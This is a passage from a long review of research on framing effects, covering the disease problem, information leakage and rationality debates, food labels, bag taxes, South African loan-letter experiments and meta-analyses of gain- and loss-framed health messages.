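Some evidence suggests that participants used the exact figures when these mattered more. In a separate problem, they chose between a certain $1 million and a gamble worth $1.39 million on average but with a 1% chance of paying nothing. About 55% took the gamble, well above the share who gambled in the gain frame, where the options were equal on average. Zhou and colleagues had found no significant effect of expected value, but their options differed by only about 20%. A large enough difference may lead people to rely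 on the figures instead of the gist, although the problems also differed in other ways.

Individuals in the study also varied. In both problems, 49% of the accountants and 42% of the students made the same kind of choice, either taking the sure option twice or gambling twice. Among the rest, taking the sure option for gains and gambling on losses was far more common than the reverse, by 113 to 20 among accountants and 301 to 75 among students. An average effect of 35 points can therefore occur even when many people's choices do not change with the frame.

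Other professionals are susceptible to framing too. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, reports four experiments with 1,337 people, including financial advisers and leaders at a hospital and in local government. The first three used problems adapted to the participants' jobs. Framing affected choices, but whether people chose for themselves or for somebody else made no consistent difference.

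Attempts to predict who is most susceptible have had little success. Wyszynski and Diederich gave 43 students five scales that measure how people think and approach risk, such as whether they enjoy analysis or trust their intuition. None of the scales was significantly related to how often a student answered differently in the two frames. Students did so in 67% of the paired choices, but random answers would differ about half the time. With only 43 people, a correlation also had to be about 0.3 or more to be significant. In an online follow-up with 262 people, some of the scales were related to how much the frame changed the overall share of gambles, but again none was related to the number of inconsistent answers. Marketers therefore have little basis for predicting a smaller framing effect in a customer who likes to think things through.

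### Age and time pressure

Evidence on age is also a reason to doubt that framing effects come from poor arithmetic. Reyna and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which framing effects emerge in childhood over the same period that number skills improve. They argue that children increasingly learn to decide by gist as they grow up. An earlier study by Reyna's group found larger decision biases in intelligence agents than in college students. These comparisons cannot separate the effects of age, education and experience, but they give no reason to expect framing to work only on young or inexperienced people.

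Time pressure may strengthen framing effects because people have less time to notice that two descriptions mean the same thing. In the rapid-choice experiment with 43 students, the difference between frames was about 10 percentage points when students had three seconds to answer and about 26 when they had one. But they always completed the three-second block first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the increase.

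Experiments with longer time limits have found the opposite. Svenson and Benson (1993) reported a smaller framing effect when people had to answer within 40 seconds. Igou and Bless (2007) found a smaller effect with a 35-second limit than with a 95-second limit, and argued that framing grows when people have time to go beyond the information given. Both patterns could be right, because people with only one second may only be able to react to a word or colour that signals gain or loss. Half a minute is enough to read the whole problem, but may leave less time to think of reasons for one option.

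That explanation is speculative, since no single experiment here covers the whole range from one second to a minute and a half. But it does mean that knowing people decide quickly is not enough to predict a larger effect. Glancing at a notification is different from hurrying through a form, and experiments on the disease problem may not be a good guide to either.

### Learning the risk by experience

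The three experiments that let people sample the programmes' results had conflicting findings. Kühberger points out that participants in one of them looked at only about seven results before choosing, about half from each programme. Someone who draws three or four results from the gamble has a 20–30% chance of never seeing the one in which all 600 people survive. Someone who has seen "200 people saved" three times also can't be sure that the fourth draw will be the same. Because these participants weren't choosing between a known certainty and a known gamble, a weaker framing effect is hard to interpret.

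Framing effects can occur without a written description if experience sets the reference point. In a lottery experiment by Mishra, Gregson and Lalumière (2012), some people started with nothing and chose between gains, while others started with the maximum and chose between losses. The usual framing effect appeared both when people read the odds and when they learned them by experience.

Researchers have run similar experiments with animals, which cannot read a frame. Marsh and Kacelnik (2002) trained 14 starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven, then let them choose between a certain four pellets and an even chance of two or six. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven. Kühberger reports that starlings, and in other experiments rats, capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and bonobos, responded to such changes much as people do in the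 classic problem. Researchers still dispute whether this shows that animals frame outcomes.

A reference point explains the starling result better than the contrast between "some" and "none", which is hard to apply because every option gave the bird some food. Prospect theory may therefore be right that people and animals judge outcomes against what they expect, even though its formulas fail when a written option leaves out half of the outcomes.

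## Whether responding to a frame is a mistake

Tversky and Kahneman thought framing effects ruled out any single theory of both how people choose and how they should choose. Their 1986 argument can be set out in three steps:

1. A theory of how people should choose must include description invariance, because redescribing the same options gives nobody a reason to choose differently.
2. People regularly choose differently when the description changes.
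3. A theory that includes invariance will therefore get people's actual choices wrong.

They concluded that "no theory of choice can be both normatively adequate and descriptively accurate" (quoted by McKenzie and colleagues). This follows if the first two steps are right. Some critics reject the second step because they doubt the descriptions were equivalent for the people who read them. Others reject the first because they think a rational person may sometimes respond to a frame.

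If framing effects are mistakes, they should weaken when people notice them, whereas sensible inferences from the wording should depend on who is speaking and what the reader already knows.

### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

In ordinary speech, a number often sets a minimum. Someone who says they have $10 for a taxi isn't lying if they have $12. If readers of the disease problem take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure programme may save more than 200, which is better than a gamble that saves 200 on average. If they take "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure programme may save fewer than 200, and the gamble is better. People who read the numbers this way have a good reason to choose differently when the wording changes.

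Mandel tested this idea in an experiment published in 2014 and described in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015). Participants chose between plans for 600 people in a war-torn region, then said how they had understood the number in the sure option. Most (64%) had read it as "at least" that number, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the sure option stated both numbers, such as 200 saved and 400 not saved, only 24% chose "at least" and the framing effect disappeared.

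The order of the questions is a weakness, because people who have just chosen the sure option may say they read "200" as "at least 200" to justify their choice. *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Claus put unrelated tasks between the choice and the question about the numbers. This time 79% said they had read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect appeared both in this group and among the other participants.

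A more direct test is to add the word "exactly". In another of Mandel's 2014 experiments, 58% of readers chose the sure option in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame with the usual wording, a gap of 32 points. When the text said "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. But each version had only about 38 readers, so the margin of error on the 16 points is about 22 either way, and the result is compatible with no framing effect or with the full 32 points.

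Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with the word "exactly" added and about 98 people per version, and still found a strong framing effect. They also reported results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who used "exactly" whenever he ran the problem in class. Among 250 of his students, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Claus and Walch used the German word *genau* and found a smaller but significant effect, with 52% choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame.

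Framing effects also occur where an "at least" reading is unlikely. Fisher (2017) gives the example of describing an operation by the chance of surviving or the equivalent chance of dying, which together cover every patient. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that anyone reads a stated prize in a money gamble as a minimum. The "at least" account also predicts no effect when both options are completely described, but DeKay found one. DeKay also found that the wording of the gamble influenced choices nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option, although in Mandel's data fewer people read the gamble's numbers as minimums.

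Another of Claus and Walch's experiments suggests that a phrase's tone affects choices apart from the numbers it allows. They compared the German equivalents of "up to" and "at most". Both set a maximum, but only "up to 200 people will be saved" sounds like good news. "At most 200 saved" leaves room for fewer survivors and "at most 400 die" leaves room for more, so if readers considered only the range of possible outcomes, both phrases should reverse the usual framing effect. "At most" did reverse it, with 42% choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 56% in the loss frame. "Up to" produced the usual effect, with 59% choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 45% in the loss frame.

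Some readers probably read the number as a minimum, especially when the text doesn't mention the rest. But much of the framing effect remains without that reading, so it isn't the main explanation.

### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

Another objection applies even if readers take the numbers as exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that researchers had been using the wrong test of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each must be true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from the speaker's use of one rather than the other. Descriptions can be logically equivalent without being information equivalent, and then a rational listener may respond to them differently.

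The reason is that nobody can place a bare fact in a listener's head. As Sher and McKenzie explain in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, the listener learns that a speaker said "half empty", which is a different fact from the speaker having said "half full". Suppose speakers are more likely to use description A when some background condition C holds:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows from the rules of probability that a listener should think C more likely after hearing A than after hearing the alternative, B:

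P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Sher and McKenzie used dice to test how speakers choose a frame. Some participants had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. Each rolled the die six times and described the result. The researchers had weighted some of the dice so that black could come up three times out of six on either kind. When it did, 83% of people with a mostly white die described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of people with a mostly black die. Speakers tended to mention whichever colour had come up more than they would expect from the die's sides.

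A listener could use this habit to judge which die was rolled. Suppose they think the two dice are equally likely and hear that black came up three times out of six. The chance that the die is mostly white is then 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If they hear instead that white came up three times, which describes the same rolls, the chance is about 21%.

To test listeners, Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass of water and an empty one, and asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both glasses now held the same amount, but people asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that had been full. Follow-up questions showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the task, so they seem to have inferred the cup's earlier state from the wording without trying to.

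Frames can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In another experiment, participants read about either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one, with the same share of successful projects, and then described its record to a supervisor. They were more likely to give the number of successes for the brilliant team. This may help explain an older finding that people gave more funding to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. If speakers usually mention successes when they admire a team, the first description implies a recommendation.

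The reference point in this account differs from the one in prospect theory, as Gigerenzer points out in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*. Here, the reference point is the level the speaker considers normal, which the listener infers from the speaker's words.

None of this shows that such inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Leong and others that comes closer. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and valued the player more highly after the first description. A second group read the same descriptions and gave lower estimates of how well a typical player shoots after reading "made", which makes 40% look better. A third group read the complete record, 40% made and 60% missed, along with one of the second group's estimates. Their valuations differed in much the same way as the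 first group's, although they had all read the same description of the player.

The inferences were therefore enough to produce the effect, though other processes could contribute when people read an ordinary frame. In a second experiment, people who knew more about basketball showed a much smaller effect when judging the player but the usual effect when judging a medical treatment. This is expected if frames leak information, because someone who already knows the typical shooting rate has less to learn from the wording.

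Participants in framing experiments usually don't know that the frames are assigned at random and so carry no information. They are applying a habit that serves them well in conversation. A more serious problem for the argument than random assignment is that it justifies only the direction of the response, not its size. Sher and McKenzie say that leaked information "qualitatively justifies" the usual effects. A shopper who pays twice as much for "75% lean" beef may still be reading too much into the label.

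### Why the disease problem is harder to explain this way

Leakage fits attribute framing well because the listener has only one thing to judge. If a speaker's positive wording suggests that a treatment has an unusually good survival rate, the listener should rate the treatment more highly.

The disease problem describes both options in the same frame, so even if "saved" shows that the speaker is optimistic, the optimism applies equally to the gamble and the sure programme. To explain the framing effect this way, researchers would have to show that speakers describe both options with "saved" when the sure one is the better choice and with "die" when the gamble is.

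Sher and McKenzie looked for such a pattern in preliminary experiments. In one, people read complete descriptions of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described them to an imaginary committee, choosing their own frame. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure option is therefore some evidence of the speaker's preference. If half of all speakers preferred each option, a listener who heard the sure option described in terms of lives saved could infer a 63% chance that the speaker preferred it.

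But whichever option they preferred, participants tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die. They rarely produced the matched "saved" or "die" versions from the classic problem, so the experiment doesn't show what those versions would convey. Sher and McKenzie wrote that "we do not know" whether leakage matters in risky choice, and McKenzie and colleagues still considered it unestablished in 2025.

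### Choosing without a complete ranking

Invariance still holds if frames leak information, but the test of whether two frames are equivalent becomes stricter. McKenzie and colleagues also argue that invariance assumes rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If so, there is usually one best option, and someone who chooses differently in two uninformative frames must have chosen wrongly at least once.

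Slightly improving one of two options can show whether someone who can't choose between them is indifferent or has no ranking of them. Suppose someone can't choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. If they were exactly indifferent, they should prefer the sure option once it saves 201. If they agree that saving 201 is better than saving 200 but still can't choose between saving 201 and the gamble, they had no ranking of the original options. They could then take the sure option in one frame and the gamble in the other without choosing something they consider worse. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022) make the same point about other changes of context in *Rational Choice in Context*.

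Preferences can be incomplete because values are imprecise. Someone comparing flats on location and size might think a point of location is worth between two and three points of size. For this person, a flat that scores 5 on both is better than one that scores 4 on location and 6 on size, since the extra point of location outweighs one point of size. But if the second flat scores 7.5 on size, the trade is one point of location for 2.5 of size, and the person's values don't determine which flat is better. Rationality does not obviously require a more exact figure.

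The possibility that people's preferences are incomplete is a good reply to the claim that every framing effect exposes a wrong choice. It is weaker as an explanation of any particular experiment. A framing experiment alone cannot distinguish participants who have no ranking of the options from those who have one but failed to apply it. Incompleteness, like exact indifference, also permits a framing effect without predicting its direction.

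Individually harmless choices can also add up to a worse outcome. Someone who holds the sweetened option might swap it for the gamble in one frame, then swap the gamble for the original sure option in another. They had no preference against either swap, but they end up with 200 lives saved instead of 201.

Similarly, in the problem with a sure gain of $240 and a sure loss of $750, most students chose a pair of options that was $10 worse whatever happened. McKenzie and colleagues accept that such cases are errors, because avoiding a plainly worse result doesn't depend on having complete preferences or on what people might infer from the wording. They doubt that many real decisions have this structure, and suggest that people protect themselves by sticking to their earlier choices. Still, the example gives Tversky and Kahneman's conclusion some support that doesn't depend on invariance, because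 a theory that forbids plainly worse choices will fail to predict what those students did. But people who switch in the disease problem aren't necessarily making the same kind of error.

### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) argues in *Against extensionality* that some framing effects are rational even when a person knows that both descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the killing as obeying the goddess or as murdering his child. Each description brings out a real reason, and Bermúdez thinks Agamemnon can rationally value the act differently under each.

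Macbeth can prefer bravely taking the throne to doing his duty to the king, and prefer doing his duty to murdering the king, even though he knows that taking the throne is murdering the king. On the standard view, these preferences contradict each other. Bermúdez thinks they may accurately reflect a conflict that Macbeth has not resolved, and that a person who could see the act in only one way would understand it less well. Bermúdez applies the idea to self-control, where people deliberately redescribe a temptation, and to cooperation and fairness.

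Kühberger replies that the argument is hard to extend to equivalent descriptions. It is difficult to defend having one attitude to a project with a 70% chance of success and another to the same project when it is described as having a 30% chance of failure. The frames in the Greek story work more like emphasis frames, since "murder" and "obedience" draw attention to different considerations. McKenzie and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they note that Bermúdez doesn't use his theory to explain simple risky-choice effects and that the theory of choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled.

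Agamemnon and Macbeth hold both descriptions in mind and struggle with them, while a participant in the disease problem normally sees only one. Bermúdez's argument is a good defence of people who reframe a decision for themselves, but a weaker defence of people who accept whichever frame they are given without considering another.

### What participants think of their own answers

Kahneman and Tversky came to think that the people making the choices should decide whether two problems were the same. They also reported that participants who saw their conflicting answers were puzzled and wished to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the pair published no figures to support this claim. In two experiments from 1993, Deborah Frisch asked people who had answered the disease problem differently in the two frames whether the frames should be treated alike. In one experiment 69% said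 yes, and in the other 47%.

McKenzie and colleagues ran three experiments of their own, which also tested whether arguments changed people's minds:

| Task | Response to the frame | Views before any argument | After arguments for and against invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient whose doctor says "80% cured" or "20% remain sick" | Not measured | Not reported separately | Just over half thought being influenced was in the patient's interest, with no significant effect of the arguments |
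| Rating beef as "85% lean" and "15% fat" | 45% gave different ratings | Differing was slightly unreasonable overall (4.7, midpoint 6), but slightly reasonable to those who had differed (6.4) | Overall rating rose to 5.4, and 2% changed their rating of the beef |
| Disease problem in both frames | 71% chose the sure option for gains, 55% for losses | Differing was slightly reasonable overall (0.4 on a scale from −3 to 3), and more so to those who had differed (1.3) | Almost no change |

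In the first experiment, participants read an argument for invariance, an argument about leakage, both, or neither. In the beef experiment, 15% of participants changed their ratings when they saw the two descriptions side by side, mostly to make them match, so a minority treated the difference as a mistake. The arguments that followed had little further effect and, if anything, made people slightly more tolerant of differing answers.

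These results count against the claim that people generally regret responding to frames, but they are weaker evidence that responding is reasonable. People may defend an answer because they have just given it, which would explain why those whose answers had differed between frames were more tolerant of the difference than those whose answers had not. The beef question asked how lean the meat was compared with other beef on the market, which a speaker's choice of wording might reveal. The figures for the disease problem cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments.

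McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that Nielsen and Rehbeck got rather different results in 2022 with a different method. In that study, people first said which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. They could then reconsider any choices that broke those rules, and many changed their choices. Asking people to endorse a rule in advance may make consistency look more attractive than asking whether an answer they have already given was reasonable, and neither method gives a neutral count of mistakes.

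### When readers know why someone chose the frame

If attribute framing works partly through leakage, its strength should depend on the relationship between speaker and listener. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this with 73 pairs of students. In each round, one student chose between two equivalent frames and the other used that frame to guess the reference point. Both scored a point for a correct guess in the first 16 rounds, but in the next 16 the student who chose the frame scored only when the guess was wrong.

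While the students' interests matched, the frames were informative, and the guessers drew different conclusions from different frames. Once their interests conflicted, the students choosing the frames stopped basing their choice on the reference point, and the guessers stopped drawing systematically different conclusions. The conflict always came second, so boredom or practice might have contributed. The scoring also made the conflict of interest obvious, which it seldom is when someone reads a food label.

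Advertising can make a frame uninformative even if nobody means to mislead. If every seller writes "75% lean", whether or not the beef is leaner than average, a shopper can learn nothing from that choice of wording. A shopper who realises this should ignore the frame, but others may keep trusting it as they would a helpful friend's description.

An effect measured with a neutral experimenter may therefore overestimate the effect of a message that readers recognise as persuasion, or the effect on readers who know what is typical. Some effect may remain, because "lean" may still call up pleasant associations in someone who distrusts the seller. To check whether trust matters, a researcher could test the same two wordings under the seller's name and under an independent laboratory's name. If the difference in responses to the wordings is much smaller under the seller's name, trust in the speaker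 was probably contributing to the effect.

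## Product descriptions, prices and persuasive messages

Shops and health campaigns usually describe a product, state a price or urge people to do something, rather than offer a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble. The relevant evidence therefore comes from studies of attribute framing, price wording and goal framing. Most of these studies measure what people think of a product or say they will do. Far fewer measure what people buy or do, and the two kinds of result don't always match.

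### Ground beef, before and after tasting

In 1985, Levin and colleagues found that people thought they would be more likely to buy ground beef if its description gave the percentage of lean meat rather than fat. Three years later, Levin and Gaeth let consumers eat the beef, which narrowed the gap in ratings between the "75% lean" and "25% fat" labels.

Levin and Gaeth explained this with an averaging model, in which a person's rating of a product is a weighted average of everything they know about it. Suppose people would rate a product 8 out of 10 based on the label "75% lean" alone, and 5 based on "25% fat". If they would rate the taste 7 and they weight taste and label equally, their overall ratings become 7.5 and 6. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.5, and it shrinks further if they give taste more weight.

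If this model is right, a label should matter most for a first purchase and less for a product the customer already knows. It should also keep more of its influence when customers can't check the claim by using the product. For example, they can't tell by eating a yoghurt whether it is good for their heart, as they can tell whether a burger is greasy.

Poor and Isaac (2023), in *Affective debiasing*, found that attribute framing effects weaken when people focus on their emotions while consuming a product. Kühberger takes this as a sign that the effect depends more on thinking than on feeling, and says that it shrinks or disappears once people have tried the product.

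### From liking a food to buying it

Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food*, combined results from 25 articles. They had hoped to include studies of actual behaviour but found none. On a seven-point scale, positive wording raised people's attitudes to a food by an average of 0.51 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Their intentions to buy or eat the food barely changed (−0.01 points on average, with a similar margin of error).

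Framing affected what people thought of a food but not whether they planned to buy it, perhaps partly because the two sets of results involved different kinds of framing. About three-quarters of the attitude results concerned a specific product, such as ground beef, compared with 28% of the intention results. A quarter of the attitude results came from labels, while all the intention results came from advertisements and other messages. Many of the 25 articles also compared the advantages of eating something with the disadvantages, which is closer to emphasis or goal framing than to describing a food as "lean" or "fat". The 1985 beef study did find an effect on how likely people thought they were to buy.

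The effect on intentions averaged zero but varied a lot across studies, more than the effect on attitudes did. Positive wording worked better in some studies and negative wording in others.

The evidence that wording affects sales is weaker still. A shopper can like a product slightly more and still not buy it, because it costs too much or because they always buy another brand. A better rating changes a purchase only if the shopper was already close to buying. A company that has tested two labels by asking for ratings therefore knows little about which will sell more, and would have to sell the product under both labels and compare sales to find out.

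Dolgopolova and colleagues also conclude that labels are better than other messages at influencing attitudes, but their analysis doesn't support this. Their regression predicts the average rating in each group, not the difference between the two frames. It shows that ratings were 0.59 points higher in studies that used labels, but this could be because those studies involved more appealing foods.

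### A charge or a reward

Prices are easier to study because researchers can observe what people pay for. In Thaler's credit-card example, shops could describe the same price difference as a surcharge for using a card or a discount for paying cash. Similarly, a shop can charge customers for taking a disposable bag or reward them for bringing their own.

In *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* (2018), Tatiana Homonoff compared a tax with a bonus of the same size, using observations of shoppers around Washington, D.C. A 5-cent tax on disposable bags reduced the share of customers who used them by more than 40 percentage points, while a 5-cent bonus for bringing a reusable bag had almost no effect.

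Homonoff's result is consistent with loss aversion, but loss aversion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With the 1992 parameters, a loss of 5 cents weighs as much as a gain of about 13 cents. Loss aversion could account for the result only if a 13-cent bonus would have changed the behaviour of 40% of customers, even though a 5-cent bonus changed hardly anyone's. Zeif and Yechiam's experiments also found no loss aversion for small amounts.

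The tax and the bonus also differ in more than wording. Both make it 5 cents cheaper to bring a bag than to take one, but every shopper is 5 cents better off under the bonus. To make them equivalent, the shop would have to add 5 cents to every bill before paying the bonus. A new tax may also attract publicity, make taking a bag seem wrong, or lead cashiers to ask customers whether they want one. The study is good evidence that a small charge can work where a small reward fails, but weaker evidence that a shop could get the same result by renaming a price difference.

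### Loan letters in South Africa

A South African lender tested wording in 2003 by mailing loan offers to 53,194 former clients. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues helped design the letters and analysed the results in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* Borrowing was a serious decision, since the median loan was 1,000 rand (about $150), roughly a third of the median borrower's monthly income.

The researchers randomly varied both the letters' content and the interest rate offered, from 3.25% to 11.75% a month, so they could compare the effect of a change in content with that of a cheaper loan. Overall, 8.5% of clients applied before their deadline. Each cut of one percentage point in the monthly rate, or about 13% of the average rate, raised the share who applied by 0.3 percentage points.

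| Change in the letter | Kind of change | Effect on applications, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that borrowing elsewhere costs more, instead of that borrowing here costs less | Strict frame | −0.24 |
| Stating the interest rate as well as the monthly payments | Close to a strict frame | +0.25 |
| Suggesting no particular use for the loan | Emphasis | +0.59 |
| Showing one example loan instead of four | Amount of information | +0.68 |
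| Comparing the offer with a competitor's rate | Added information | −0.02 |
| Showing a photo of a woman instead of a man | Image | +0.57 |
| Mentioning a mobile-phone raffle | Added information | −0.23 |
| Saying that staff speak the client's language | Added information | −0.43 |
| Calling the rate "special" or "low" | Added praise | +0.01 |

Each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.5 to 0.7 points, so only the effects of the single example, the woman's photo and the lack of a suggested use are statistically significant.

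The first row is the only clear case of a frame in the strict sense, because saying that a loan costs 100 rand a month less here than elsewhere is equivalent to saying that it costs 100 rand a month more elsewhere. The second row comes close, because clients could work out the rate from the loan's size, length and monthly payment, though few could do so in their heads. Suggesting a use for the loan is emphasis framing. It didn't change the terms either, since every letter said that clients could spend the money on anything, but mentioning school fees or home repairs draws attention to a particular reason for borrowing.

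Bertrand and colleagues expected the loss wording to attract more borrowers, citing an earlier field experiment in Israel (Ganzach and Karsahi, 1995) in which a loss-framed message led to more credit-card use than a gain-framed one. In South Africa, the loss wording attracted slightly fewer applications, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect plausibly lies between −0.75 and +0.27 points. Even at the top of that range, the loss wording would increase applications no more than cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point.

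The letters also expressed the comparison in different units, such as rand per month or rand over the whole loan. These are strict frames as well, but too few clients received each version to compare their effects usefully.

Other predictions also failed. Bertrand and colleagues expected clients to respond to a photo of someone of their own race or gender, but clients didn't. The lender was so confident that mentioning the client's language would help that it insisted on including the line in most eligible letters, but the estimated effect was, if anything, negative. The researchers had expected the three features that did raise applications to work, but they describe their overall success at prediction as modest.

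Each of those three features increased applications by about 0.6 percentage points. Cutting the interest rate by a quarter would have had about the same effect, because these clients weren't very sensitive to price. The 0.6 figure is probably an overestimate. An effect had to reach roughly 0.55 points to be statistically significant, so a smaller true effect could reach significance only if chance inflated the estimate.

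Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. The analysis included 13 content variables, so there was about an even chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level. A joint test of all 13 gave p = 0.07 for applications and p = 0.04 for loans obtained. The content of the letters probably affected demand, but the evidence for any single feature is weaker.

A change in the terms of the offer had one of the largest effects. The letters gave clients between about two and six weeks to apply, and an extra two weeks raised applications by about 3 percentage points, more than four times the effect of the best change in content. Some psychologists would have predicted the opposite, reasoning that a short deadline discourages procrastination.

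### Gain messages for prevention, loss messages for detection

Health organisations differ in how they use goal framing. *Concrete Messages Increase Healthy Eating Preferences* contrasts two American approaches to anti-smoking messages. The American Cancer Society has recommended describing how health improves after quitting. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run advertisements in which former smokers describe what they lost, including the ability to speak.

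Rothman and Salovey proposed in 1997 that the best frame depends on the behaviour a message promotes. *Promoting the Avoidance of High-Calorie Snacks* explains that exercise, a healthy diet and sunscreen are unlikely to lead to anything bad, so gain messages should work better for them. A mammogram or an HIV test may reveal a serious illness, so loss messages should work better for these tests. This uses "risk" more loosely than prospect theory does, but the hypothesis could still be right.

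Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen used two meta-analyses to test whether gain messages are more persuasive for disease prevention and loss messages for disease detection. The first, in 2007, covered 93 studies of prevention, and the second, in 2009, covered 53 studies of detection. Both found the predicted difference, but it was tiny, with correlations of about 0.03 and 0.04. A correlation of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of 0.06, or about 51.5% of people complying after a gain message and 48.5% after a loss message. Even these differences came mostly from studies of dental hygiene in the first analysis and breast-cancer screening in the second.

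O'Keefe and Jensen combined attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff separated them in a 2012 analysis of 94 studies. They found no reliable effect on attitudes or intentions. Gain messages were better than loss messages at changing prevention behaviour, with a correlation of 0.083, or a d of about 0.17, but the two did not differ reliably for detection behaviour. Kühberger lists a 2020 meta-analysis by Nabi and colleagues as another with very small effects.

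Two more recent reviews cover narrower topics. *Effects of Message Framing on Cancer Prevention and Detection Behaviors* (Ainiwaer, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) combined 24 randomized trials with 11,637 participants. *The effects of gain-loss framed message on physical activity attitudes* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined 10 trials with 1,355 adults who exercised too little. In the table below, a positive d favours gain messages and a negative d favours loss messages.

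| Evidence | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallagher and Updegraff, prevention | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | 0.17 |
| Ainiwaer and colleagues, cancer prevention | 0.02 | −0.05 | No trials |
| Ainiwaer and colleagues, cancer detection | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Jiang and colleagues, physical activity | −0.60 (−2.09 to 0.90) | 0.10 (−0.12 to 0.33) | 0.15 (−0.04 to 0.34) |

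The large figure of −0.60 for attitudes to physical activity comes from only three trials with 344 people, and its range is so wide that readers can conclude almost nothing from it. The other effects on attitudes and intentions are close to zero, and the effects on behaviour are small and in the direction that Rothman and Salovey predicted.

Ainiwaer and colleagues reported the effect on cancer detection as an odds ratio of 0.76. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people who read a loss message go for screening, an odds ratio of 0.76 means that about 43% of those who read a gain message would go. A difference of seven percentage points would be valuable to a national screening programme. But the estimate comes from only six studies, all on breast or cervical cancer, and the odds ratio could plausibly be as high as 0.90, which would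 mean 50% against 47%.

It is also strange that a message should change whether people go for screening but not whether they intend to. Ainiwaer and colleagues found almost no effect on attitudes or intentions, even when they looked only at breast and cervical cancer. The message might remind people what is at stake, or most people may say they have good intentions right after reading any health message, leaving little room for a difference. Or the effect on behaviour may be exaggerated, since the review excluded unpublished work and most of the behavioural data were self-reported.

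Ainiwaer and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the advantage of loss messages fades after six months. The odds ratio was 0.76 within six months and 0.73 afterwards, so the estimated effect was slightly larger in the later period. It lost statistical significance only because the later estimate was less precise.

A similar problem affects Jiang and colleagues' comparison with earlier reviews. They found no significant effect on physical activity and concluded that their result differed from the modest advantage for gain messages in those reviews. But their estimate of 0.15 is almost the same as Gallagher and Updegraff's 0.17. They simply had fewer trials, and they rated the certainty of their evidence on behaviour as low.

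Small trials explain much of the confusion. An effect of 0.15 would reach significance in only about one in seven trials with 70 people in each group. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* found that, while people were still receiving the messages, gain messages significantly outperformed loss messages in five of 11 studies of intentions and one of six studies of behaviour. A small effect would produce many null results, so counting significant results is a poor way to distinguish a small effect from none.

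### Whether moderators hide larger effects

Defenders of goal framing reply that the average effect can be close to zero because a message helps with some people and backfires with others. If gain messages have a d of 0.3 for half the audience and −0.3 for the other half, the average is zero even though the frame affects both halves. A feature that changes the size or direction of an effect is called a moderator.

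Researchers have suggested many moderators of framing effects. One, which Rothman and colleagues added to their theory in 2008, is whether a person is mainly concerned with making progress or with staying safe. Someone who cares most about progress should respond to the prospect of gaining or missing something good, and someone who cares most about safety should respond to the prospect of suffering or avoiding something bad. Other proposed moderators include how much people know about the subject, how far ahead they think and how active they already are.

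Messages with the same frame can also differ in wording. "Exercise keeps your heart healthy" and "exercise helps you avoid heart disease" are both gain messages because both state a benefit of exercising, but the first mentions something good and the second something bad. Loss messages vary in the same way. If that difference matters, a study that mixes the two kinds of wording may miss an effect.

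The results of goal-framing trials differ by more than chance, which partly supports the defenders. In Ainiwaer and colleagues' review, about 78% of the variation between trials in people's intentions reflected real differences rather than sampling error. But when the researchers removed one unusual study, the figure fell to 34%, and the average effects stayed close to zero. That study therefore accounts for much of the variation, which leaves less for a moderator to explain.

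Jiang and colleagues found some evidence that the effect of framing on physical activity depends on the audience. Among adults under 60, gain messages had a d of 0.38 for behaviour, with a range from 0.13 to 0.63. Loss messages did better in individual studies of people with spinal cord injuries and older adults with diabetes, perhaps because people who are already ill see inactivity as more dangerous. But these comparisons are between trials, and the trials with younger participants may also have differed in their messages, their countries or how they measured exercise.

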